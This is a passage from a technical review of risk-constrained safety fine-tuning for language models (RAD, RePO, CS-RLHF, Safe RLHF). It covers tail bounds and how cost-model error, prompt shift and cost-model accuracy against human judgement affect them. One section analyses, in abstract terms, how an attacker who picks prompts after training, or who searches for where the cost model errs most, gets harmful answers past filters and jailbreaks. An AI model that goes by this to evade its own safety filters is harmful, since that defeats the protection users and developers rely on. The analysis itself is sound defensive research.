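A language model builds its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies a risk measure at each step. CVaR and the entropic risk measure, which is the logarithm of an average of exponentials, both fit the framework. The calculation works backwards from the end of the answer. The value of choosing a token depends on the risk measure of what may follow it, which in turn depends on the risk of what may follow the next token.

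Such a nested measure differs from the CVaR of the finished answer and is usually much more conservative. Suppose a model makes two choices, each with a 10% chance of going wrong, and the answer has a cost of 10 if both go wrong and 0 otherwise. One answer in 100 is harmful, so the worst 10% of answers have an average cost of 1, which is the CVaR at level 0.9. In the nested calculation, the worst 10% of second choices after a bad first choice have a cost of 10. The worst 10% of first choices are the bad ones, so the nested risk is also 10. A limit on nested risk can therefore force a model to avoid sequences that are very unlikely to end in harm, and its threshold doesn't translate simply into a share of harmful answers.

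Zhang and colleagues accept the extra caution because the nested form makes optimization tractable. Minimizing the CVaR of the whole answer generally produces policies whose next step depends on the full history of costs, whereas nested measures obey the kind of step-by-step recursion that reinforcement learning relies on. Their main theoretical claim is that, under what they call mild assumptions, aligning the model first for reward and then for safety recovers the optimal policy of the combined problem. This result concerns which policy is optimal and does not give the probability that a trained network meets the limit. They also list noise in human preference data, including disagreement between annotators, as a source of risk, but their method does not address it, even though such noise can cause errors in the cost model.

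### RAD: lower costs at every quantile

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu and colleagues compare the new model's whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. Let $Q_\pi(q)$ be the cost below which a share $q$ of the new model's answers fall. If $Q_\pi(q)\le Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)$ for every $q$, then the new model's cost is no higher at any quantile, including the median and the 99th percentile. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance, and under it the mean and every CVaR would also be no higher.

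Their method, RAD, does not enforce dominance itself. It requires a minimum amount of improvement:

$$L_w(\pi,\mathrm{ref})=\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q),\,0\big)\,dq\ \ge\ \kappa$$

The weights $w(q)$ determine which part of the cost distribution counts. CVaR at level 0.9, for example, counts only the top 10% of costs. Other increasing weights give other spectral risk measures, the family of weighted averages of ordered costs that includes CVaR and the mean.

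The formula counts only the quantiles at which the new model is better. Where it is worse, the maximum is 0 and the deterioration disappears from the calculation. Corollary 3 in the paper brings it back. If $\rho_w$ is the spectral risk measure with weights $w$, then a model that satisfies the constraint has

$$\rho_w(\pi)\ \le\ \rho_w(\mathrm{ref})-\kappa+L_w(\mathrm{ref},\pi)$$

The last term is the reverse violation, the weighted amount by which the new model is worse. The constraint guarantees an improvement of $\kappa$ only if this term is zero.

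The reverse violation can be positive even when the constraint holds. Suppose, as before, that the reference model gives 90 answers with cost −2 and 10 with cost +10, so its CVaR at level 0.9 is 10. A new model gives 95 answers with cost −12 and 5 with cost +60. Among the worst ten answers, five improve by 22 points and five worsen by 50. The weighted improvement is 11, which satisfies the tail-weighted constraint for $\kappa=10$, the value used in the experiments. But the reverse violation is 25, and CVaR rises from 10 to 24.

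Chittepu and colleagues say that the reverse violation typically approaches zero near convergence, but they present this as an observation about training and do not prove it. Their comparisons report only the difference between the two terms, so readers can't see how large each one is. This gap looks avoidable, because the difference exactly equals the change in the spectral risk measure $\rho_w$, and constraining $\rho_w$ directly would therefore ensure the improvement unconditionally.

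The implementation also approximates each cost distribution by a finite set of quantiles from sampled answers, and it smooths the improvement term so that gradients exist. The paper's Theorem 1 gives a gradient estimator for this smoothed problem. As with chance-constrained fine-tuning, there is no confidence statement for new samples, even from the same prompt distribution.

RAD has an advantage over HC-RLHF because its constraint doesn't depend on where zero falls on the cost scale. Both methods train their cost models on comparisons alone, which leaves the zero point arbitrary. RAD uses only differences between two cost distributions, so adding 5 to every score doesn't affect its constraint, but the same change could turn a pass into a failure in HC-RLHF. Shifts that vary from prompt to prompt remain a problem for both methods, because they can change the order of answers to different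 prompts.

### A limit on every answer

Peng and colleagues, who named safety compensation, return to the strictest per-prompt bound, which Safe RLHF had relaxed, with the threshold at 0. Their method, RePO, turns it into a penalty on positive costs:

$$\min_\pi\max_{\lambda>0}\ \Big[-\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\hat c(x,y),0)\big]\Big]$$

plus the usual KL penalty. Their Theorem 1 establishes that this problem is equivalent to the strict one. The reason is that the average of $\max(\hat c,0)$ is zero only if no answer has a positive cost. If any does, the inner maximization can make the objective as bad as it likes by increasing $\lambda$, so the only acceptable policies are those with no violations.

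During training, the algorithm splits each batch into two groups by cost. Answers with a cost of 0 or less contribute only to the reward objective, so the model gains nothing by lowering their cost further. For answers with a positive cost, the objective is $(r-\lambda\hat c)/(1+\lambda)$, which puts more weight on reducing cost as $\lambda$ grows. Unlike the multiplier in Safe RLHF, $\lambda$ never falls. Peng and colleagues note that $\lambda$ is not a true Lagrange multiplier, because the theory behind multipliers usually requires some policy to satisfy the constraint with a margin, and a strict limit may rule out any such policy.

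The equivalence is of limited use for actual language models because they give every possible answer a nonzero probability. A single possible answer with a positive cost therefore violates the strict limit, so neither of the two problems has a solution. RePO also caps $\lambda$ to keep training stable, whereas the proof requires $\lambda$ to grow without bound.

A weaker statement survives the cap. Let $J$ be the objective without the cost penalty (average reward minus the KL term), and suppose that some policy $\pi_0$ has no positive costs. Any policy $\hat\pi$ that exactly maximizes $J$ minus the capped penalty must do at least as well as $\pi_0$, and rearranging gives

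$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[\max(\hat c,0)\big]\ \le\ \frac{J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

If safety lowers reward by 5 points and the cap is 10, the average positive cost is at most 0.5. By Markov's inequality, at most 10% of answers can then have a cost of 5 or more. The share with a cost above 0 has no such limit, since every answer could have a cost of 0.5. The intended limit on every answer therefore becomes a limit on an average, in which negative costs cannot offset positive ones. Even this limit holds only if training finds the exact optimum.

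Theorem 4.1 of Certifiable Safe RLHF (CS-RLHF), a 2025 method, bounds an expectation at an exact optimum of the training objective. Reinforcement learning on a large network is not guaranteed to reach such an optimum, so the bound may not hold for the model a developer actually has. A certificate in the ordinary sense would apply to that model, as the held-out test in HC-RLHF does for the mean. A bound on an expectation also does not limit how bad the answer to any one prompt may be.

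RePO's experiments are more encouraging than its theorem. Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with Wachi and colleagues' SACPO. The table gives the average cost and the share of safe answers, both measured by the cost model used in training, and the share that GPT-4 judged safe.

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
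| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The Alpaca rows are the best evidence for the idea that penalizing only positive costs prevents compensation. RePO and Safe RLHF have similar average costs there, but 3.9% of RePO's answers are unsafe, compared with 9.4% of Safe RLHF's. RePO also scored higher on helpfulness with both starting models.

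Peng and colleagues describe the comparison with Safe RLHF as an ablation, an experiment that changes one component to isolate its effect. The Alpaca comparison doesn't meet that definition, because they used the model that Dai and colleagues had released instead of training their own, so other differences may contribute. They did train Llama with both methods, but RePO's average cost is also much lower there, so the result could come from less compensation or from more safety training overall.

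Even with RePO, 3.9% of the Alpaca model's test answers and 8.5% of the Llama model's scored above zero on the cost model used in training. The strict constraint of Theorem 1 allows none. GPT-4 judged 28.0% of the Alpaca model's answers and 31.4% of the Llama model's to be unsafe. Those answers were mostly to different prompts, so the gap between the cost model's rates and GPT-4's does not measure the cost model's error, but it does show that the violation rate can be low on one score and set of prompts and much higher on another.

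### The methods side by side

| Method | What it limits | Score | Prompts | What the theory establishes | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC-RLHF | Mean cost | Learned cost, from comparisons only | Same distribution as the safety set | Returns a model over the limit with probability at most δ | No control of the tail; zero point has no anchor |
| Chance-constrained fine-tuning | Share of examples with damage above τ | Lost likelihood of a reference safe answer | A fixed safety dataset | Meeting the ramp condition implies the chance constraint | Small-batch estimates; no bound for new prompts |
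| RA-RLHF | Nothing; maximizes average reward of the worst share α | Sentiment or toxicity reward | Training prompts | No guarantee for the final model | No threshold or confidence level |
| Risk-aware stepwise alignment | Nested risk of cost, token by token | Cost from preference data | Training distribution | Stepwise alignment recovers the optimal policy, under assumptions | No direct translation into a share of harmful answers |
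| RAD | Minimum improvement on a reference model | Learned cost, from comparisons only | Training distribution | Spectral risk falls by κ if reverse violations vanish | Nothing forces them to vanish |
| RePO | Cost of every answer | Learned cost, with safety labels | Training prompts | Penalty problem is equivalent to the strict limit | Real networks cannot meet the strict limit; capped penalty |
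| CS-RLHF | Expected cost | Learned cost | Training distribution | Bound at an exact optimum | Training may not reach the optimum |

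## How classifier error and new prompts change a tail bound: the mathematics

Most of the theorems in the previous section limit a learned score on prompts drawn from a fixed distribution, but developers and users care about true harm on the prompts that people actually send. Limiting true harm requires one correction for the cost model's mistakes and another for the change in prompts. The correction for mistakes grows as the tail shrinks, so the same average error weakens a limit on the worst 1% of cases far more than a limit on the average. A smaller tail helps with changes in prompts, because a limit on it covers a larger change.

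The learned cost of a response is $C=\hat c(x,y)$, and its true harm is $C^*=c^*(x,y)$. Their difference is meaningful only if both use the same scale, and learned scores often have no natural scale. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) note that a sentence with a toxicity score of 0.85 could be very toxic in a workplace conversation but acceptable in historical research. The examples below put both costs on a scale from 0 to 1, where a harmful response has a true cost of 1 and a harmless one has a true cost of 0. Log-odds scores, like those of Safe RLHF, would have to be converted first.

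### Chance limits and the harm among accepted responses

Suppose the cost model flags every response that scores above the threshold and accepts the rest. Every harmful response is then either accepted or flagged, so

$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{accepted})\,P(\text{harm}\mid\text{accepted})+P(\text{flagged})\,P(\text{harm}\mid\text{flagged})$$

If the cost model flags 1% of responses and 2% of the accepted ones are harmful, then harmful accepted responses make up $0.99\times0.02=1.98\%$ of all responses. The flagged ones add between 0 and 1%, depending on how many are false alarms. The true rate of harmful responses is therefore between 1.98% and 2.98%, although the language model meets a chance constraint with $\alpha=1\%$ as measured by the cost model.

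A smaller $\alpha$ does little about this, because the constraint acts only on the flagged share. If training brought that share down to zero and 2% of accepted responses were still harmful, the true rate would be exactly 2%. In general,

$$P(C^*>\tau)\ \le\ P(C>\tau)+P(C\le\tau,\ C^*>\tau)$$

The chance constraint caps the first term on the right. The second term is the harm the classifier misses, and measuring it requires checking the classifier against human judgement.

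The missed-harm term has to be estimated from the trained model's own responses, because training can change the share of harmful responses that the cost model catches. Suppose 10% of a model's responses are harmful before training and the cost model catches four in five of them, so that missed harmful responses make up 2% of the total. Training then replaces every flagged response with a harmless one. The cost model misses all the harmful responses that remain, so its detection rate falls from 80% to 0%, even though the cost model is unchanged and the policy has not learned any new way to exploit its errors.

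A safety margin helps against small errors. For any margin $m\ge0$, a response with true cost above $\tau$ either has a learned cost above $\tau-m$ or has a true cost that exceeds the learned one by more than $m$, which gives

$$P(C^*>\tau)\ \le\ P(C>\tau-m)+P(C^*-C>m)$$

Suppose true harm is graded from 0 to 1 and a developer wants few responses above 0.8. Limiting the share of responses with a learned cost above 0.3 leaves a margin of 0.5. If the learned cost falls short of true harm by 0.02 on average (counting overestimates as zero), then by Markov's inequality it falls short by more than 0.5 in at most 4% of cases. The margin covers smaller errors, but it doesn't help with a dangerous answer that the cost model scores near zero.

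### CVaR limits: error divided by the size of the tail

For CVaR, start from the minimization formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced. For any number $\nu$, $C^*-\nu$ is the sum of $C-\nu$ and $C^*-C$. The positive part of a sum is never larger than the sum of the positive parts, so

$$\max(C^*-\nu,0)\ \le\ \max(C-\nu,0)+\max(C^*-C,0)$$

Take averages, divide by $1-\beta$ and add $\nu$ to both sides:

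$$\nu+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(C^*-\nu,0)]}{1-\beta}\ \le\ \nu+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(C-\nu,0)]}{1-\beta}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(C^*-C,0)]}{1-\beta}$$

The left side is at least $\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(C^*)$ whatever $\nu$ is, because CVaR is the minimum of that expression. Now choose the $\nu$ that makes the first two terms on the right as small as possible. Their sum becomes $\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(C)$, and the result is

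$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(C^*)\ \le\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(C)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(C^*-C,0)]}{1-\beta}$$

The correction includes only underestimates of harm. Swapping $C$ and $C^*$ gives a bound in the other direction, and the two bounds together show that the true and learned CVaR differ by at most $\mathbb{E}|C^*-C|/(1-\beta)$, the mean absolute error divided by the tail probability.

Prashanth and Bhat (2019), in *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates*, prove the slightly stronger result that the gap is at most $W_1/(1-\beta)$. Here $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the costs in one distribution must move to turn it into the other. Moving each response's learned cost to its true cost is one way to do this, so $W_1$ is never larger than the mean absolute error.

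The distance $W_1$ between the learned and true cost distributions can be much smaller than the cost model's error rate. Suppose the model flags 1% of responses, all of them harmless, and misses the only harmful ones, which make up another 1%. The learned and true costs then have identical distributions, so $W_1$ is zero, and both CVaRs at level 0.99 equal 1. But if training removes the flagged responses, the learned CVaR falls to 0 while the true one stays at 1. A match between the two CVaRs before training is therefore weak evidence that they will match afterwards.

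### When the worst case happens

A cost model with a mean error of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 can miss all of a language model's harm. Suppose 2% of the language model's responses are harmful, each with a true cost of 1, and the cost model scores every response 0. The cost model is right on 98% of responses, but the CVaR computed from its scores is 0 at every level. The true CVaR of a harm of size 1 that occurs at rate $t$ is $t$ divided by the tail share, up to a maximum of 1 (Shapiro, 2017, *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Programming*).

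| Level β | Largest gap that the inequality allows | Gap for the cost model that misses all harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the mean) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.98 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 1 |

The inequality is exact up to level 0.98 and empty beyond it, because no gap on this scale can exceed 1. In general, once the tail probability is no larger than the mean error, knowing the mean error does not narrow the possible values of the true CVaR. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports about 92% agreement between its cost model and human safety judgements. If the other 8% were all missed harm, the correction would be 0.8 at level 0.9, and the bound would be empty from level 0.92.

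Knowing how many of the errors are false alarms can give a much better bound. If three quarters of the 0.02 consists of false alarms, only the remaining 0.005 counts, and the correction at level 0.99 falls from 2 to 0.5. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that a cost model trained on comparisons can give a safe response a positive score merely because it is slightly more harmful than another safe response. Such false alarms make the trained model less helpful but don't loosen an upper bound on harm.

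How the errors are spread matters even more. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, explains that CVaR belongs to a family of risk measures that are subadditive, which means that the risk of a sum is never more than the sum of the risks. Applied to $C^*=C+(C^*-C)$, it gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(C^*)\ \le\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(C)+\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(C^*-C)$$

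The correction is now the average of the worst underestimates. If the cost model underestimates every response by 0.02, that average is 0.02 at every level. If it is exactly right on 98% of responses and underestimates the other 2% by 1, the average at level 0.99 is 1. Both cost models have a mean error of 0.02, but only the first gives a usable tail bound.

Concentrated errors do even more damage if severity has no upper limit. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of methods that optimize for the worst distribution in a set, explains that when only the average distance probability moves is limited, the worst case moves a small share of it very far. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) limits the damage by assuming that the costs have a finite $p$-th moment $M$, and gives a case in which a disturbance of size $\varepsilon$ changes CVaR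 by $M^{1/p}\varepsilon^{1-1/p}$ divided by the tail share. For example, suppose a cost model misses one response in 10,000, with a true cost of 1,000, and all other costs are zero. The mean error is 0.1, but the true CVaR at level 0.99 is 10 and the learned one is 0, a difference that matches the formula with $p=2$.

### How much change in prompts a CVaR limit covers

So far the prompts have come from $D$. A CVaR limit also gives some protection when they don't, because CVaR equals the worst expected cost over a whole set of altered distributions:

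$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(C)=\max_{w}\Big\{\mathbb{E}[w\,C]\ :\ 0\le w\le\frac{1}{1-\beta},\ \ \mathbb{E}[w]=1\Big\}$$

The weight $w$ says how much more common a case is in the altered distribution than in the original. A weight of 3 makes it three times as common, and a weight of 0 removes it. For any allowed $w$ and any $\nu$,

$$\mathbb{E}[wC]=\nu+\mathbb{E}[w(C-\nu)]\ \le\ \nu+\mathbb{E}[w\max(C-\nu,0)]\ \le\ \nu+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(C-\nu,0)]}{1-\beta}$$

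The first step uses $\mathbb{E}[w]=1$, the second replaces $C-\nu$ with its positive part, and the third uses the cap on $w$. Minimizing the right side over $\nu$ gives CVaR, so no allowed reweighting has an expected cost above CVaR. The reweighting that gives the full weight $1/(1-\beta)$ to the worst $1-\beta$ share of cases and none to the others (with a partial weight where cases tie at the edge) reaches CVaR, because its expected cost is the average of those worst cases.

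Shapiro derives this dual form with the tail share as the parameter. Rockafellar uses the level $\alpha$ instead and prints the cap as $1/\alpha$, but his own minimization formula implies $1/(1-\alpha)$, which is also the cap in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025). At level 0.95, the correct cap is 20, while the misprinted one is about 1.05 and would allow almost no reweighting.

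With a cap of 20, a CVaR limit covers any group of users whose prompts make up at least 5% of $D$. If 5% of training prompts are medical questions and a hospital's staff ask nothing else, each medical question is 20 times as common among their prompts as in training. A limit of 0.1 on the true CVaR at level 0.95 then guarantees that at most 10% of the answers they get are harmful. The developer doesn't need to know about the hospital or label any prompts as medical. *DORO* (2021) uses this property to protect the worst-off group in a dataset without group labels, given only the size of the smallest group. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) similarly interprets CVaR as the loss on the worst subpopulation of at least a given size.

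The same allowance covers a user who samples $n$ answers to a prompt and keeps the most harmful one. The probability of keeping a particular answer $y$ is at most the sum of its probabilities over the $n$ tries, which is $n\,\pi(y\mid x)$. Keeping the worst answer therefore reweights the answers by a factor of at most $n$, and a limit at level 0.95 covers up to 20 tries. The factors multiply, so if the user's type of prompt is four times as common as in training, the limit covers only five tries.

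A limit on the chance of exceeding the threshold is simpler to transfer. If no case becomes more than $k$ times as common, the share of cases over the threshold grows by at most a factor of $k$. Shapiro uses this bound to calculate the limit needed in training. For example, to keep the share under 5% when cases can become up to 20 times as common, the share on $D$ must stay under 0.25%.

### Shift and classifier error together

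A change in prompts can also make the cost model's errors more common. Let $Q$ be an altered distribution that stays within the cap. Its true expected cost is at most $\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(C^*)$, and the earlier inequality turns that into a statement about the learned cost:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[C^*]\ \le\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(C)+\frac{\mathbb{E}_D[\max(C^*-C,0)]}{1-\beta}$$

With a mean underestimate of 0.02 and a level of 0.95, the second term is 0.4. For example, suppose all the missed harm falls on the medical questions, which make up 5% of training prompts. If 40% of the answers to them are harmful, that is 2% of all answers. The cost model flags nothing and the learned CVaR is 0, yet the hospital's staff get harmful answers 40% of the time. A developer might well consider both the size of the shift and the average error acceptable.

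The dual form also shows a limit of comparing a model with a reference model. Chittepu and colleagues argue that stochastic dominance, under which the new model's cost is no higher at any quantile, gives direct control over potential failures outside the training distribution. But dominance compares the two models' worst groups of users, which can be different people. Suppose the reference model answers harmfully only on one type of prompt, which makes up 2% of $D$, and the new model answers harmfully only on a different type, which makes up 1%. The new model dominates, so for any cap, its worst reweighting is no more harmful than the reference model's. Yet someone who sends only the second type of prompt gets no harmful answers from the reference model and only harmful answers from the new one.

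### Beyond the cap

The factor a particular user needs depends on how much more common their prompts are than in training. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) proves that capping how much more common any set of cases can become is the same as capping the weight of each case. If a type of prompt made up 0.01% of training and a user sends nothing else, that type becomes 10,000 times as common, so some prompt of that type must have a weight of at least 10,000. A CVaR limit with a cap of 20 guarantees little for this user, and full coverage would require a CVaR level of 0.9999.

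Some protection remains if costs can't be negative. The worst $1-\beta$ share of cases has a total cost of $(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(C)$, and a smaller tail inside it can't have more. For a factor $k$ above the cap, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[C]\ \le\ k\,(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(C)$$

With $k=10{,}000$ and $\beta=0.95$, the bound on this user's harm rate is 500 times the CVaR limit, so even a CVaR of 0.001 would allow a harm rate of 50%. The step fails when costs can be negative, as in Safe RLHF, because low costs elsewhere in the tail can offset high ones.

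To promise the same user a harm rate below 5% through a limit on $D$, the developer would need a true harm rate on $D$ below five in a million. Testing that with 90% confidence would take about 460,000 random prompts, with people judging every answer and finding none harmful. For a cap of 20, about 920 would be enough. The test needs so many prompts because the developer doesn't know which rare type will matter. If the developer knew, 45 prompts of that type with no harmful answers would support the same 5% limit.

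Prompts with zero training probability fall outside the calculation altogether, since no weight can make an impossible case common. Shapiro assumes from the start that every alternative distribution gives zero probability to whatever the reference distribution rules out. He notes that without this assumption any distribution splits into a part that the reference covers and a part that it gives no probability at all. If a share $\gamma$ of users' prompts falls in the uncovered part, then on the 0–1 scale

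$$\text{harm rate}\ \le\ (1-\gamma)\times(\text{bound on the covered part})+\gamma$$

If 3% of the prompts from a whole population of users are of a wholly new kind, the bound loosens by at most three percentage points, which can be tolerable. But for a user who sends only such prompts, $\gamma$ is 1 and the bound gives no guarantee.

A topic that appears in training is not necessarily covered, either. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (2026), which applies CVaR to a regression problem with several environments, warns that covering a shift in the training data doesn't necessarily bound the risk in the environment with that shift, because the noise there may follow a different distribution. A similar case for language models is a request about chemistry disguised as a play. $D$ can contain many chemistry questions but few with that wording, and the reweighting argument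 applies only if the cases within a topic keep the form they had in training.

### Who chooses last

Every bound so far fixes the policy and then draws a prompt at random. An attacker studies the finished model and then picks the prompt. The two orders lead to different quantities:

$$P_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}(C^*>\tau)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_x\,P_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}(C^*>\tau)$$

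If 1% of prompts always produce a harmful answer and the others never do, the left side is 1% and the right side is 100%. An attacker can find a harmful prompt without any skill by drawing prompts from $D$, with a 63% chance of hitting one within 100 tries and a 95% chance within 300. The attacker can then reuse or publish it. Attackers who use the model's answers to guide their search may need far fewer tries.

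A CVaR bound can hold even when the attacker chooses prompts after seeing the model. In Shapiro's general problem, a decision-maker minimizes the largest expected cost over a set of distributions, so an opponent can choose a distribution with full knowledge of the decision. The bound therefore holds against an attacker who knows every weight in the network, provided that the attacker's prompt distribution stays inside the set. But an attacker who always uses a single prompt $x$ reweights $D$ by a factor of $1/D(x)$ at that prompt. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ strings of 20 tokens, so a typical nonsense string of that length needs a factor of at least about $10^{100}$, even if $D$ gives every string some probability.

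Adding difficult prompts to $D$ changes which prompts it covers, but an attacker can still choose prompts after the model is trained. Chaudhary and colleagues want to reduce toxic output even on adversarial prompts, but their training prompts come from a fixed dataset, so they train on the tail of that dataset. Collecting new attack prompts after each round of training improves $D$ for the next round, but the next attacker then searches for prompts that make the new model fail.

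For this reason, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that jailbreak prompts, which people write to get answers a model was trained to refuse, make guarantees for each case essential. How much per-prompt limits help depends on which of their two forms the developer can enforce.

| Gap | Limit on each prompt's mean learned cost | Limit on every response's learned cost |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost prompts offset high-cost ones | Closed | Closed |
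| Users send a different mix of prompts | Closed | Closed |
| Attacker chooses the prompt last | Closed for the mean learned cost | Closed for the learned cost |
| Attacker samples the same prompt repeatedly | Open | Closed |
| Cost model misses harm | Open | Open |

The milder form still averages over the answers to one prompt, so repeated sampling can produce a harmful answer. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, 100 samples will include at least one harmful answer 63% of the time.

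The strict form closes that gap. A filter can guarantee it, though fine-tuning can't. Chen and colleagues' method samples several candidate answers, keeps those with a learned score below a cut-off, and declines to respond if none remains. Every answer that passes therefore satisfies the limit on the learned score, whatever the prompt.

Missed harm then becomes the whole problem. If $C\le\tau$ for every prompt and response, all that follows for true harm is

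$$C^*\ \le\ \tau+\max_{x,y}\,(C^*-C)$$

The largest error now matters rather than the average, because an attacker can look for the prompt where the cost model is most wrong. The cost model that is right on 98% of responses but misses all the harm would let every harmful answer through the filter without ever violating the strict limit. A better cost model makes the attack harder, since the attacker needs a prompt that produces a harmful answer with a low cost score. But a guarantee would have to rest on the maximum error over all prompts and responses, which random testing is a poor way to find.

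Shapiro gives an example of how poorly samples can estimate a worst case. He adds up 100 independent random numbers, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the largest possible total is 100. Observing a total of at least 90 with probability close to 1 would take about $10^{14}$ samples. In contrast, the sampling error for the average of the highest 5% of totals shrinks at the usual rate, in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

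## Cost models checked against human judgement

People have to read and judge responses to find out how much harm a cost model misses, because its scores alone don't show this. Several teams have published comparisons of human judgements with cost model scores. These comparisons differ in who judged the responses, which responses they read and which errors the design could detect. All of them need a cut-off between harmless and harmful scores, which is 0 in most of the methods described so far.

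### What a score of zero means

Chittepu and colleagues left the label terms out of HC-RLHF because they consider these terms an artificial way to raise the cost of harmful responses and lower the cost of harmless ones. Without the terms, the scores of all responses to a prompt can shift by an offset specific to that prompt. More comparisons would not determine the offsets, because annotators always compare two responses to the same prompt.

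Suppose one prompt asks for a bread recipe and another asks how to poison someone. Both recipes in the data are harmless, but annotators prefer the one that doesn't suggest tasting raw dough. The two answers to the poison prompt are a refusal and working instructions. If the comparisons imply a gap of 2 between the recipes and a gap of 6 between the poison answers, then scores of −1 and +1 for the recipes and −3 and +3 for the poison answers fit the data. Scores of +4 and +6 for the recipes and −9 and −3 for the poison answers fit equally well. With this second set of scores, a limit of 0 rejects both recipes and accepts the poisoning instructions. A trained network is unlikely to learn offsets this bad, because it scores similar texts similarly, but the comparison data don't rule them out.

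In practice, other parts of the training setup determine the offset. In the second and third rounds of Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues added a small penalty on the square of each score. If a developer used that penalty with comparisons alone, each prompt's scores would centre on 0, because that minimises the sum of their squares for given gaps between them. Zero would then mark the average answer to each prompt rather than the boundary between harmless and harmful answers. One of the two harmless recipes would count as harmful, and if both answers to another prompt were dangerous, the milder one would count as harmless.

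Whether the label term in Safe RLHF prevents this depends on how strongly the labels pull compared with the comparisons.

### The five-response counterexample

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that the comparisons can win. In its example, annotators label two responses safe but consistently rank B as slightly more harmful than A. The example holds A's score at −0.9 and looks for the score $C$ that training would give B. With $N$ comparisons between them and $K$ labels, the part of the loss that involves $C$ is

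$$\mathcal L(C)=-N\log\sigma(C+0.9)-K\log\sigma(-C)$$

The first term falls as B's score rises above A's, and the second falls as B's score drops below 0. Setting the derivative to zero gives the point where the two balance:

$$\frac NK=\sigma(C)\,\big(1+e^{\,C+0.9}\big)$$

At $C=0.1$ the right side is $0.525\times3.72$, or about 2. So if there are twice as many comparisons as labels, B gets a score of about +0.1 and counts as harmful despite its label. A set of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, or $(K-1)/2$ comparisons per label. This ratio reaches 2 at five responses and keeps growing with $K$, so according to the paper, more responses make the problem worse.

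The algebra is correct, but the counts do not match the loss that Dai and colleagues published. Their formula includes a label term for both responses in every comparison, so B's label counts once for each comparison that B appears in. With $K=N$, the balance point moves to $C=-0.45$, on the safe side. B's score also settles below 0 however many responses annotators rank as less harmful than B, as long as those responses all score below 0. At $C=0$, each label term pulls B's score down with a strength of one half, while each comparison pulls it up with a strength of $\sigma(C_j)$, where $C_j$ is the other response's score. Since $C_j$ is negative, $\sigma(C_j)$ is less than one half.

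Holding A's score fixed also affects the result. A's own label and its comparisons with B both push A down, and the further A falls, the less the comparisons push B up. Even with two comparisons per label, B ends up above 0 only if A stays above about −1.1. With A at −4, B settles at about −1.6.

A second example in the same paper puts the safe response where the Safe RLHF loss formula expects the more harmful one. This gives a loss of 12.2 for a pair of responses that the cost model scored correctly, which the paper takes as evidence that the loss over-penalizes safe responses. With the two responses in the right places, the loss is about 0.44.

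Comparisons could still distort the zero point in a real cost model. A network can't set each score separately, the penalty on squared scores keeps A from falling far, and annotators sometimes rank a response they labelled safe as more harmful than one they labelled harmful. Any distortion could also run the other way, which the paper does not discuss. If annotators compare a mildly harmful response with worse ones, the comparisons push its score down, and if the score fell below 0, the harm would be missed. How often either error occurs would have to be measured.

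### Accuracy in Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues tested their cost models on held-out preference data from crowdworkers. About 200 candidates applied, and the 70 who stayed had matched at least 90% of the researchers' answers in a trial. The researchers then checked a sample of at least 10% of each batch and accepted the batch if at least 90% of the sample agreed with their judgement. They also trained a "unified" model on data from all three rounds and used it only for evaluation.

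| Cost model | Ranking accuracy | Safe/harmful accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 74.47% | 95.62% |
| Round 2 | 76.07% | 84.54% |
| Round 3 | 74.17% | 85.88% |
| Unified | 70.44% | 85.83% |

The ranking figures may be close to the best possible, even though they look mediocre. Crowdworkers agreed with each other on safety 66.53% of the time. If each worker independently picks the truly more harmful response with probability $p$, two workers agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which equals 0.665 at $p\approx0.79$. A perfect cost model would then match a single worker's ranking only about 79% of the time. This calculation is rough because real comparisons vary in difficulty, but it suggests that the ranking test can barely distinguish a good cost model from a perfect one.

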